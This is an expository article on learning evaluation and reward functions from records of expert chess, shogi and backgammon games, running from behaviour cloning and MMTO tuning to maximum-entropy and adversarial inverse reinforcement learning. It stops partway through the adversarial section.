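# Learning reward functions from expert games, and how the choice of games shapes the learned player

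## What a record of expert play contains and what can be learned from it

Learning from expert games is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to play from records of games by strong players. The simplest methods copy the players' moves. More ambitious methods infer the players' goals from their moves, express those goals as a scoring rule, and build a player that scores well under that rule. Programmers have applied both kinds of methods to chess, shogi (Japanese chess), Go, backgammon, poker and video games.

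The wider field, imitation learning, also covers robots and vehicles. Its methods learn from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and the actions somebody took in them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) uses "demonstration" only for data that include the actions, because some learners see only how the situations changed. Board games supply complete demonstrations in large numbers. By June 2026, the free chess site Lichess had published 7.95 billion rated games of standard chess. Board games also have rating systems and very strong programs, so researchers can measure a learned player's performance far more exactly than a learned driver's.

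### One game

In January 2025 J. Nigel Metge, rated 1885, had White against the grandmaster Gabor Nagy, rated 2469, in the first round of the New Zealand Chess Congress. They drew after 69 moves each. The file that Lichess publishes for this game opens with the names, ratings, result and time limit (90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move). The 138 moves follow in order, almost all of them with the time left on the player's clock and a numerical assessment of the position by Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any human. The file contains no positions, but any chess program can rebuild them by replaying the moves.

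A *state* is the situation a player faces. In chess it is mostly the position on the board, but it also includes whose turn it is, which castling moves and en passant captures remain legal, and the counts needed for the drawing rules. This is enough to determine what can legally happen next, but it may not be enough to predict the move of a person who is following a plan and watching a clock. After move 28, for example, Metge had under two minutes left and Nagy had 29 minutes. The predictor of human moves in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) therefore also receives the seven preceding positions, and the predictor in *Otter* (2026) takes account of time.

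An *action* is a legal move. A *policy*, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The record contains only one choice from a human player's policy per position, not the policy itself.

The *reward function* scores single steps or outcomes. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual one for chess, which gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw, 0 for a loss, and nothing before the game ends. The *value function* V^π(s) is the total reward a player can expect from state s onwards if play continues under policy π. With this reward function, the value of a chess position is the expected result of the game.

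Reward and value differ in the middle of the game. After his 20th move, Nagy had received no reward, but he stood much better, and his position had a value of about 0.70.

| Position after | Stockfish's assessment, in pawns (minus favours Black) | Approximate value for Black | Reward paid to Black at this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20...axb5 | −2.32 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 21...Qa7 | −4.06 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 24.Rf1 | −3.55 | 0.79 | 0 |
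| 24...Rbc8 | −1.35 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 25...Qd7 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 69...Kxe3 | game over | none left to come | 0.5 |

Stockfish's column comes from an *evaluation function*, a program's numerical estimate of how good a position is. A chess program searches some moves ahead and uses this function to score the positions where the search stops. The traditional form is a weighted sum of dozens or hundreds of terms, such as w₁ × material + w₂ × mobility + w₃ × king safety + …. Current versions of Stockfish use a small neural network instead. The unit is the pawn or the centipawn, a hundredth of a pawn.

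An evaluation function need not be a value function. It only has to put positions in a useful order, and its units have no fixed meaning in terms of results. Lichess converts one to the other with a curve fitted to real games, which simplifies to

winning chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns)).

A level position scores 0.5, so the figure works as an expected score with draws counted as half. An advantage of 232 centipawns gives 0.70. The curve flattens at the ends, so losing 300 centipawns from a level position lowers the expected score by 0.25, while losing 300 from a lead of 1,000 lowers it by less than 0.05.

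### Ratings, and whose value it is

The *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength. Only differences between ratings matter. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, the formula predicts

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Nagy's lead was 584 points. Since 10^(−584/400) is about 0.035, his expected score was 1/1.035, or 0.97. He scored only half a point, so the rating system lowers his rating and raises Metge's. Lichess rates its own games with Glicko-2, a later relative of Elo. Its ratings come from a different pool of players than over-the-board ratings, so a 1900 in one should not be read as the same strength as a 1900 in the other.

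Researchers also use the formula in reverse, to estimate the relative strength of programs from their results. A program that averages a score of 0.64 against its predecessor over many games is about 100 points stronger. Monroe and colleagues report a gain of just over 100 points from using their new network design in Leela Chess Zero, a leading open-source engine, and note that major engine releases rarely gain more than 50.

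Nagy's 0.97 is also a value, for the starting position. After White's first move, Black's value on Lichess's curve is about 0.48. Neither number is wrong, because they assume different players. Lichess uses games among 2300-rated players as its benchmark, so 0.48 is the score Black can expect when two such players continue. The 0.97 assumes that a grandmaster continues against Metge. A value always depends on a policy, so it is incomplete unless the policy is given too.

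### Three things to fit to the same record

The most direct way to use the record is to fit a policy π to the moves. *Behaviour cloning* does this by ordinary supervised learning, without a reward, taking each position s as the input and the move played, a, as the correct output. It makes the recorded moves as probable as possible by adjusting π to maximise the sum of log π(a | s) over the data.

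The standard test of such a model is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the human played. Monroe and colleagues reach 57.1% with Maia-3 on 884,049 positions from Lichess games, against a previous best of 55.9%. The test leaves out the first ten moves of each game, which a model can memorise, and everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds. No model can be perfectly accurate. If players like Nagy choose one move 60% of the time in a given position and another 40%, the best possible predictor is right 60% of the time.

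Accuracies from different tests are hard to compare. The older model Maia-2 scores 52.0% on these positions, but *Otter* quotes 53.25% for it from another test, a difference as large as the gap between Maia-3 and its nearest rival. Accuracy also does not track playing strength in any simple way. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tried to imitate weaker humans by limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look, but the strongest version was still the best at predicting the moves of almost every class of player. The original Maia, a network the paper trained on human games, came much closer to human play.

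A copied policy is useful for anything that depends on what people will actually do. It can serve as a practice opponent that errs like a person, help a teaching program anticipate a pupil's mistake, or guide a search, as in *Matilda* (2026). But behaviour cloning does not distinguish good moves from bad ones, so it trains the policy to imitate Nagy's 24...Rbc8, which Stockfish marks as a blunder, just as it would any other move.

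Fitting a value function means predicting the result from the position. Every position in the Metge game gets the label "draw", including the ones in which Black was close to winning. The labels from a single game are therefore very noisy, and the noise averages out only over a great many games. Narayanan and colleagues trained one network with two outputs, a policy that predicts the move and a value function that predicts the result. They used 256 million Lichess positions, spread evenly over players rated from 400 to 2800.

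Their experiments show why it matters whose value a program learns. In 500,000 positions from real games, they replaced the next move with either Stockfish's choice, which is best if perfect play follows, or the move with the highest predicted result for a human of that player's rating. The network then played each game out 64 times in the human's place. The second kind of move won over 2% more for players rated 800, and about 0.3% more for players rated 2400, whose play is closer to perfect. The same network chose the moves and simulated the humans, so the setup partly determined the result. A trial with 20 people and 600 games is better evidence, though it was small and used only positions where the network predicted a large gap between the two moves. The moves chosen for human value clearly beat Stockfish's for players rated below 2000 but made no difference for the strongest players.

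Expert games can also be used to learn a reward or evaluation function that explains the moves. A player who gives up a pawn to expose the enemy king in effect judges the exposed king to be worth more than the pawn, and enough such decisions show how much king safety is worth. Programmers of chess and shogi engines have tuned evaluation functions this way. Inverse reinforcement learning, the general version, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be good or likely. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from asking "how" an expert acts to asking "why".

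Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, argued that the reward often gives "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy does (quoted in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In chess, a handful of piece values covers even positions that no master has ever reached. A reward may also remain useful when conditions change. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces before play, memorised opening moves are useless from the first turn, but a rook is still worth roughly as much as in ordinary chess. Unlike a program that only copies moves, one that has a reward can also use it to guide search or practice, and may end up playing better than the people it learned from.

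These fits would agree for a perfect player, who would always play a move with the highest value. Human players do not always do so, and the same games can therefore yield a policy that predicts 24...Rbc8 and a value function that scores it below another move.

### Why infer a reward when the rules define winning

The rules of chess already contain a reward function, so we don't need a record of 7.95 billion games to learn that players want to checkmate. But the reward comes only when the game ends. Nagy made 69 moves and received a single reward of 0.5, which applies equally to the 23 moves that raised his winning chance to 0.79 and the two that lost that advantage. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem: how to divide credit and blame among all the steps that led to a delayed result.

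The moves of a game carry far more information than its result. A chess position typically offers 30 to 40 legal moves, so each recorded move is a choice over some 30 alternatives, and one long game holds several thousand comparisons between a move played and a legal alternative. A programmer who fits an evaluation function to master moves keeps the definition of winning and wants a function that can judge a position in the middle of a game, say at move 20. The function is fitted to the masters' judgement, including their errors. Tesauro points out that backgammon and Othello experts had, within 20 years, abandoned beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

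Backgammon provided the classic comparison between learning from expert records and learning from self-play. Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, trained the neural networks of Neurogammon on 400 recorded games in which he had played both sides, treating his move in each position as the correct answer. *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (Tesauro, 1989) reports that the program won all five of its matches at the 1989 Computer Olympiad and became the first learning program to win a tournament. Its successor, TD-Gammon, replaced the records with self-play. After each move, it adjusted its estimate for earlier positions towards its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted them towards the actual result. Over many games, the results came to influence its estimates for earlier and earlier positions. Given only the raw board as input, TD-Gammon matched Neurogammon after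 200,000 games. With Neurogammon's hand-made features added, it became much stronger than Neurogammon, and its third version lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. AlphaGo, the Go program of 2016, later combined human records with self-play.

Self-play needs a simulator and a result to learn from, and many tasks lack such a result. Some video games keep no score, or keep one that has little to do with playing well, and driving has no score. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) justifies inferring rewards on the grounds that writing a reward function by hand can be extremely hard for complex tasks. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites success in inferring cost functions for self-driving vehicles from expert demonstrations and using them on roads that were new to the vehicles.

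Games with a known score are useful for testing reward learning because the inferred reward can be checked. A researcher can hide the score from the learner, infer a reward from the demonstrations alone, and compare it with the score, or let the learned player play and count its points. Driving has no known score to compare with. The comparison also tests the method's assumptions about the players, which matters because *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* and the earlier work it draws on treat a correct model of the human as instrumental in finding the correct reward. For example, a method that assumes every move is deliberate would infer from 24...Rbc8 that Nagy preferred having a rook on c8 to winning, but we can see that he made a mistake because we know the rules of chess.

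## Learning an evaluation function by comparing the expert's move with the alternatives

When an expert chooses a move, they also reject every other legal move, and programmers of chess and shogi engines have used this fact to tune evaluation functions since the 1980s. They assume the position after the expert's move should score at least as high as the position after any other legal move, and they look for weights that make this true as often as possible.

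Let p be a position, d the expert's move in it, m any other legal move, and p.m the position after m. The evaluation function e(p, w) depends on a list of weights w, such as the values of the pieces. If e scores positions from the point of view of the player who is choosing, the assumption is

e(p.d, w) ≥ e(p.m, w) for every m.

The comparisons show which position is better but not by how much. Gomboc, Buro and Marsland, in *Tuning evaluation functions by maximizing concordance*, argue that the order is enough, because a basic search only needs to know which of two positions is better. Some techniques for speeding up the search do use the size of the difference, but they are themselves rules of thumb.

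No set of weights can satisfy every comparison from real games. Nagy's 24...Rbc8 was a blunder, but the assumption makes it Black's best legal move. Two masters may also choose different moves in the same position, which produces two contradictory comparisons. The programmer therefore needs an objective function, which gives a single number for how badly a set of weights violates the comparisons. Much of the progress between the 1980s and 2014 came from changing this function.

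### From counting violations to comparing search results

The idea is older than its use in chess. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1967 learned from expert moves by counting how often each feature of the position rated an alternative above the move the expert played, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*. The simplest objective for a whole evaluation function is also a count. Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, write it as

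J(w) = Σ_p Σ_m H( e(p.m, w) − e(p.d, w) ),

where the step function H(x) equals 1 if x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. The sums run over all training positions and all the alternatives in each. A tie counts as a violation, so the formula is slightly stricter than the assumption.

Counting is easy to understand but hard to minimise, because a small change in the value of a knight usually leaves the order of the moves, and therefore the count, unchanged. The programmer then can't tell whether to raise or lower the knight's value. Thomas Nitsche worked with an objective of this kind in 1982, and Anantharaman later maximised the agreement between a software version of the chess machine Deep Thought and human masters. Hoki and Kaneko judge that the numerical procedures in this line of work were too complicated for large numbers of weights.

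Marsland (1985) looked for a cost function that standard optimisation techniques could handle. One such function replaces the step with a square:

[ max{0, e(p.m, w) − e(p.d, w)} ]².

The penalty is zero when the expert's move is ahead and grows smoothly as it falls behind, so its slope shows which way to change each weight. But setting every weight to zero also brings the total penalty to zero, and the resulting evaluation is useless because it scores all moves equally. Marsland added constraints to keep the evaluation in a sensible range. The evidence from this work is thin. *The Bratko-Kopec Test Revisited* reports that the weights came from only about 800 positions, and Hoki and Kaneko found no results for a practical chess program. According to Gomboc and colleagues, Marsland got good results from pushing the recommended move fairly high in the ranking, but trying to force it above every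 alternative was counterproductive.

Both objectives score the position immediately after the move, when an exchange of pieces may be half finished. If a queen has just captured a defended pawn, the material count shows a gain of one pawn, although the opponent will take the queen on the next move. Chess programs avoid this mistake with a *minimax search*, which looks some moves ahead and assumes that each side picks its best move. The resulting line of play is the *principal variation*. The program evaluates the position at the end of that line, called its leaf, and assigns the score to the move that started the line. A *quiescence search* extends the lines through pending captures before the program evaluates the final positions.

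In 1988, the team behind Deep Thought, the forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, tuned about 100 parameters on 868 grandmaster games by comparing leaves. *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a post by Jim on a chess programming forum, reproduces the notes of Andreas Nowatzyk, who wrote the tuning software. Deep Thought searched each legal move three plies deep (a ply is one move by one side), plus a quiescence search. The software took the leaf scores as targets, raised the target for the grandmaster's move by a small amount, and lowered the targets for the alternatives by the same amount in total. It then fitted the weights to these targets by least squares and repeated the process.

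The method worked, but at first Deep Thought played no better. Nowatzyk concluded that matching grandmasters' moves and playing well were "not really the same thing". The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, although agreement with the grandmasters kept rising until round 20 or 30. The scores of good and bad moves also drifted closer together, which made the play erratic, so the team added a correction that kept them apart. Deeper searches during tuning gave better weights. Nowatzyk thought this might be because leaves further apart differ in more ways, so each comparison carries more information. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Jonathan Schaeffer and Paul Lu tried the approach in 1990 for their checkers program Chinook, but got nothing as good as their hand-tuned weights.

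Comparison training, the next version, began in backgammon. Tesauro argues in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training* that experts do not naturally score each move, so it makes more sense to record which move they chose. His network received two positions and learned which one the expert had preferred. It had two matching halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number. Comparing these numbers guaranteed a consistent ranking, so the network could not rank a above b, b above c, and c above a.

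In the largest and hardest class of backgammon positions, the change raised agreement with the expert from 58% to 65%, and the network needed only 300 weights, compared with its predecessor's 8,000. Its share of wins against Gammontool, a commercial program, rose from 59% to 64%.

In 2001 Tesauro published a version for chess that compared the leaves of searches. If x is the margin, meaning the score of the expert's move minus the score of the alternative, the penalty is

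[ σ(R(x)) − 1 ]², with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

R(x) leaves negative margins unchanged and multiplies positive ones by a constant greater than 1. The penalty approaches 0 when the expert's move is far ahead and never exceeds 1, even when it is far behind. Tesauro tuned fewer than 200 weights this way. Gomboc and colleagues credit the method with showing that Deep Blue's evaluation function gave too little weight to king safety in 1996. Deep Blue's team raised those weights before the 1997 rematch with Garry Kasparov. Hoki and Kaneko could not establish whether the tuning program had set any of Deep Blue's weights by itself, which weakens this case as evidence for automatic tuning.

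The upper limit on the penalty matters because experts blunder. By Stockfish's assessment, 24...Rbc8 was about 2.2 pawns worse than Nagy's best move. The table compares the penalty for that pair of moves with the penalty for a trivial difference of 0.1 pawns. The last row is Hoki and Kaneko's objective with the parameter a set to 1.

| Objective | Penalty for margin x | At x = −0.1 | At x = −2.2 |
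|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1 if x ≤ 0, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared penalty (1985) | x² if x < 0, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 4.84 |
| Comparison training (2001) | (σ(R(x)) − 1)² | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| MMTO (2014) | 1/(1 + exp(ax)) | 0.52 | 0.90 |

Under the squared penalty, the blunder counts 484 times as much as the trivial difference. It counts about three times as much under the second-to-last objective and less than twice as much under the last.

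### How Minimax Tree Optimization works

Kunihito Hoki began writing the shogi program Bonanza in 2004. Shogi is harder to evaluate than chess: players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so there are more legal moves and material counts for less. Hoki's first account of Bonanza's learning method, *Optimal control of minimax search results to learn positional evaluation* (2006), describes tuning more than 10,000 weights on about 60,000 games. Hoki and Kaneko developed it into Minimax Tree Optimization, or MMTO. Its main objective is

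J(w) = Σ_p Σ_m T( s(p.d, w) − s(p.m, w) ), with T(x) = 1/(1 + exp(ax)).

Here s is the score that a search returns, and a sets how steeply T falls as the margin grows. When a is very large, T becomes a step function and J again counts violations. The program minimises J by repeating four steps.

1. Search every legal move in every training position with the current weights, and record the leaf of each principal variation.
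2. Evaluate the leaves, subtract the score of each alternative from the score of the expert's move, and add up T over all pairs.
3. For each weight, work out whether a small increase would raise or lower J, on the assumption that the leaves stay the same.
4. Move each weight by one fixed step in the direction that lowers J, then search again.

Suppose the expert gives up two pawns for a knight, and the only alternative is a quiet move that leaves the material unchanged. The program starts with a knight worth 1.5 and a pawn worth 1.0, and a is 1. The expert's line scores 1.5 − 2 × 1.0 = −0.5 and the quiet move scores 0, so the margin is −0.5. Raising the knight's value or lowering the pawn's would increase the margin. With a step of 0.1, the weights change as follows.

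| Steps taken | Knight | Pawn | Margin | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.8 | +0.1 | 0.475 |

After two steps the program ranks the expert's exchange first. In real training, millions of other comparisons also change the two values, so the knight's value rises only if all the changes to it add up to an increase.

MMTO changes each weight by a fixed step, using only the direction of the weight's effect on J and ignoring its size. Ordinary gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect, so in the example it would change the pawn's weight twice as much as the knight's, because two pawns change hands. In shogi, the effects of common and rare features differ by more than seven orders of magnitude, so a proportional step small enough for the common features would hardly change the weights of the rare ones.

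Step 3 is approximate because the leaves can change when the weights do. If the value of a bishop falls below that of a silver general, the search will switch to capturing the silver, and the principal variation will end at a different leaf. Hoki and Kaneko prove that the score from a plain minimax search still changes continuously, and that the approximation is exact whenever there is a single best line. Small weight changes keep most of the leaves the same. Searching takes most of the running time, so the program updates the weights 32 times before it searches again.

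### Why the total of the piece values must be fixed

After two steps in the example, the knight is worth 1.7 and the pawn 0.8. Multiplying both by 10 gives 17 and 8. The program would choose the same moves, but the margin grows from 0.1 to 1.0 and T falls from 0.475 to 0.27. Multiplying by 100 brings T close to zero. An optimiser can therefore keep lowering J by scaling up the weights, without learning anything about shogi. When most comparisons are wrong, shrinking all the weights towards zero lowers J instead.

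Hoki and Kaneko saw the inflation when they applied comparison training to the 13 piece values in shogi. The expert's move already scored higher in 94% of the pairs. After about 100 rounds, all the values kept growing together, although their ratios could still be improved. MMTO prevents this by fixing the total of the 13 values at 6,500. At each step, six values go up by one unit, six go down by one unit, and one stays the same. The values settled within 40 rounds, with a pawn at 122 and a promoted rook, the most valuable piece, at 945. The worked example also keeps its total fixed, at 2.5. A separate penalty keeps the many other weights small, mainly to stop the program from fitting chance patterns in the training games.

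Fixing the scale also gives the slope a definite meaning. Hoki and Kaneko set it to 0.0273, so T changes substantially over a margin of about 100, a little less than a pawn. A pair in which the expert's move scores 2.2 pawns below the alternative then affects the weights less than 1% as much as a tied pair. This limits the damage from blunders, but the program also learns little from sound moves that its evaluation function badly misjudges, such as a deep sacrifice. Nowatzyk had considered the same trade-off for Deep Thought, reasoning that a very large error probably meant the evaluation function lacked a concept, which no change of weights could supply.

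### Results in shogi

The main training set came from 47,566 games, most of them between professionals. It contained about 4.5 million expert moves and 368 million comparisons, about 82 per move. Hoki and Kaneko tested four evaluation functions, each adding a group of terms to the previous one.

| Terms added | Number of weights added |
|---|---|
| Values of the 13 piece types | 13 |
| Positions of a king and one other piece | 60,876 |
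| Positions of both kings and one other piece | 2,425,950 |
| Positions of a king and two other pieces | 44,222,454 |

Of the four functions, the largest chose the expert's move most often, in 37% of the positions from 1,000 separate test games. It is still fast enough for play because at most about 2,800 of its features occur in any one position.

Agreement with the experts' moves does not by itself show that a program plays well, as the Deep Thought team had learned. Hoki and Kaneko therefore ran 500-game matches between Bonanza and a 2008 version of GPS Shogi, a strong program with mostly hand-set parameters. With the second function, which had about 61,000 weights, Bonanza's share of wins rose from 11.2% to 59.4% during training. Comparison training with the same terms never raised the share above 19.5%. Both programs searched 400,000 positions per move, so the improvement came from the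 evaluation function, not a deeper search.

Hoki and Kaneko also tested whether a lower value of the objective J goes with stronger play. They trained the 13 piece values from 444 random starting points and played the resulting versions against each other. Versions with a lower final J tended to be stronger, with a correlation of −0.60. When the training searches went one ply deeper, the correlation was −0.86 over 78 versions, and the versions were stronger on average. This makes the Deep Thought result look less like a general rule. However, Deep Thought had a different objective and about 100 parameters, and an experiment with 13 weights cannot show that the link holds for 44 million.

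The training searches looked only one ply ahead, plus captures, whereas a program in a real game looks much further. The largest function still kept its advantage in deeper searches, winning 77% of its games against the next largest at a playing depth of two plies and 84% at eight. The weights had evidently captured something that a deeper search did not provide.

Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006 with the earlier method and again in 2013 with MMTO. The table also lists the winners in between.

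| Year | Winner | How the winner's evaluation was learned | Bonanza's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Bonanza | Earlier version of MMTO | 1 |
| 2007 | YSS | No link to MMTO reported | 4 |
| 2008 | Gekisashi | No link to MMTO reported | 3 |
| 2009 | GPS Shogi | Variant of MMTO | 5 |
| 2010 | Gekisashi | Method influenced by MMTO | 5 (as Bonanza Feliz) |
| 2011 | Bonkras | Variant of MMTO | 2 |
| 2012 | GPS Shogi | Variant of MMTO | Outside the top five |
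| 2013 | Bonanza | MMTO | 1 |

Hoki and Kaneko report that no program with a conventional handcrafted evaluation function reached the top five between 2009 and 2013. Tournament results also depend on hardware, search and luck, so they are weaker evidence about the learning method than the matches are. GPS Shogi is the most telling case. It used a handcrafted evaluation until 2008, switched to a variant of MMTO in 2009, and won the championship that year.

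### Modest gains in chess

Chess offered less room for improvement, because programmers had already spent decades tuning evaluation functions by hand. Hoki and Kaneko kept the evaluation function of Crafty, a well-established open-source program, unchanged and added 39,312 weights for the positions of a king and one other piece. They trained these weights on 13,440 internet games between players rated 2600 or more.

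Agreement with the players' moves rose only slightly and stayed near 35%. The program also solved a few dozen more of 2,180 chess problems. Hoki and Kaneko call the differences moderate and describe the experiment as preliminary. They report no games between the old and new versions, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki, solving more test positions does not necessarily mean playing better in games. The experiment shows that expert moves held some information missing from Crafty's original evaluation function, but it does not show that adding this information made the program a stronger player.

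### What replaced the method

Chess programmers turned from matching the moves of a game to predicting its result. Hoki and Kaneko wrote in 2014 that they knew of no decent evaluation function for chess or its variants made by fitting wins and losses. In January of that year, Peter Österlund explained on a chess forum how he had tuned his program Texel this way. His method converts the evaluation of a position into an expected score with an S-shaped curve, much like the Lichess formula, and adjusts the weights to bring the expected scores closer to the actual results. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he made this kind of tuning popular.

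Game results are noisy labels for positions. Österlund used about 8.8 million positions from 64,000 games to set about 400 parameters. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Texel's Tuning Method* quotes his reasoning that positions from the same game are not independent, but that 64,000 independent results are more than enough for 400 parameters.

Neural networks then replaced the weighted sums. In 2018 the shogi programmer Yu Nasu introduced NNUE, a small network whose output a program can recompute quickly after each move. Each input in the original version combines a king's square with the type and square of another piece, which closely resembles Bonanza's second group of terms. Stockfish adopted NNUE in 2020 and later removed its handcrafted evaluation. Programmers usually train such networks to predict an engine's search score for a position, often combined with the result of the game, and take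 most of the positions from games between engines. Leela Chess Zero learns from self-play, following AlphaZero, which in 2017 reached the top level in both chess and shogi without any human games.

The features and search in these engines are based in good part on those of the earlier programs, but the engines no longer learn from human experts. Once engines were far stronger than any professional, their own scores became better training data than a professional's moves. Programmers have also stopped judging changes by how often the program agrees with the expert's move. Stockfish's developers test each change in very fast games, and confirming a small gain can take tens of thousands of them.

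### A reward, a value or neither

MMTO learns a function that gives every position a number, which a search can use in place of the rest of the game, as it would use a value. The number is not a value, because a value is the expected total reward under a stated policy and MMTO never uses the reward. If Nagy had beaten Metge after the same first 24 moves, those moves would have produced the same comparisons. The objective doesn't link a score of 300 to any particular chance of winning, so a programmer who wanted to convert scores into chances of winning would need a fitted curve like Lichess's.

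Expert moves also leave part of the function undetermined, because adding the same amount to the score of every position that can follow p changes none of the margins in p. Hoki and Kaneko restrict this freedom with two sensible design choices that don't come from the games. The score changes sign when the two sides swap places, so a perfectly symmetrical position must score zero, and the total of the piece values is fixed, which sets the scale.

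Tesauro was more optimistic about the scores in backgammon. Each half of the comparison network gives an absolute evaluation of a position, and he expected this to help with the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes. That decision depends on the player's chance of winning, so it needs a score close to the position's true value. However, the training only compares positions that can arise from the same position and roll of the dice. The scores of unrelated positions are comparable only as far as the shared weights generalize between them. Gomboc and colleagues suggest that chess evaluations are nearly consistent across positions when neither side leads by more than about two pawns, and less so beyond that.

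A player usually tries to maximize the total reward over a game, whereas Bonanza uses only the score at the leaf. We can still treat the learned function as a reward if we regard the search as a short game that ends after a few plies and gives the player the leaf's score. MMTO then looks for a reward under which the expert's moves would be the best ones, as inverse reinforcement learning does. This assumes that the expert looks exactly as far ahead as the training search, which is a poor description of a shogi professional. The assumed depth also affects the learned values. In Hoki and Kaneko's experiments, a player using the best piece values from one-ply training won only 43.6% of games against one using the best values from two-ply training.

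## Inferring a reward with inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) evaluates a reward function by the total reward it gives over a whole game, whereas Bonanza's training searches only a few plies ahead.

Nobody can test such a reward on a single position, because a pawn sacrificed on move 20 may only pay off on move 40. The program has to work out how a player pursuing the reward would play, and most methods do this in a loop:

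1. Propose a reward function.
2. Find the behaviour it produces, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by trial and error until it collects as much reward as it can.
3. Compare this behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Raise the reward for whatever the expert does more often than the learner, lower it for whatever the learner does more often, and return to step 2.

Rucker, Watson and colleagues ran such a loop on a small web game in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Players had 15 seconds to touch targets that appeared at random and vanished after a second. A strong player and a weak one each played twice, with every target worth one point, and the program inferred a reward function for each player. For example, if a player always went for nearby targets first, those targets would get a high reward. The researchers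 then used the inferred rewards to set the points that new players saw. Some of the groups that played with these points touched significantly more targets than a control group.

### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, much like a traditional chess evaluation:

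R(s) = w₁ × φ₁(s) + w₂ × φ₂(s) + …

The total reward for a game then depends only on the total of each feature. Suppose the expert in the target game touches 30 near targets and 5 far ones per game, while the learner touches 15 near and 12 far. The differences are +15 and −7, so the next reward gives near targets a positive weight and far ones a negative weight. The learner then trains again with this reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the process as a contest in which a classifier learns to tell the expert from every policy the learner has tried so far, and the learner searches for a policy that the classifier classifies as the expert's.

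A learner whose totals match the expert's earns the same reward as the expert under any weights, including the true ones. Abbeel and Ng show that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance in a few rounds, though it may never find the expert's actual reward. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with the number of features, not the number of possible states. But in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018) point out that the learner will not surpass the expert, and may do arbitrarily badly if the environment starts to behave differently while the reward stays the same.

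### A probability for every game

Different policies can produce the same totals, and feature matching does not choose between them. In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, settled the choice by giving every possible game τ a probability that grows with its total reward R(τ):

p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(R(τ′)) over all possible games τ′.

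The normalising sum Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If only three games were possible, with total rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Z would be 7.39 + 2.72 + 1 = 11.11, and the games would have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a game with chance events, such as poker, each term is also multiplied by the probability of the cards dealt.

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Maximum entropy IRL chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that reproduce the expert's feature totals, so it assumes as little as possible about the player beyond those totals. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls a later version, designed for environments with chance events, the most popular formulation of IRL.

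The model allows for mistakes because the player chooses each move with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is roughly the total reward the player can expect after move a in position s. Nagy's 24...Rbc8 lowered his expected score by about 0.17. With a reward of 1 for a win, his best move would have been only exp(0.17) = 1.2 times as likely as this blunder, but with a reward of 20 it would have been exp(3.4) = 30 times as likely. The scale of the reward therefore describes how reliably the player finds good moves, and the program can learn it from the games too.

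To fit the reward, the program maximises the average log-probability of the N recorded games:

L = (1/N) × Σ R(τᵢ) − log Z.

Raising the reward of the recorded games increases L, but raising the reward of every game equally leaves L unchanged, because log Z rises by the same amount. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the slope of L with respect to each weight is the feature's average total in the expert's games minus its average total in the games the model would produce. This is the same comparison used in feature matching, and the slope is zero when the two averages are equal.

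Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible game. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 10²⁰⁴ possible games of 138 moves, the length of the game Metge and Nagy played. In a small environment, the program can avoid listing the games by working backwards from the end, one state at a time. Ziebart used the model to predict taxi drivers' routes in a city, where a state can be a stretch of road. Chess has far too many positions for this method. Atari games are no easier, since the usual input for a learning program is a stack of four screens containing 28,224 numbers. *Hexaïssa* (Ngo and Do, 2026) adds that even estimating Z from sampled games would take extensive play in a simulator.

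### Adversarial IRL

Later methods avoid computing Z. One way is to let the learner's own games stand in for the games the model would produce. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with two networks that train against each other. The learner's policy π chooses the moves. The discriminator D estimates the probability that a given move came from the expert and not from the learner, and it has a special form:

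D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)).

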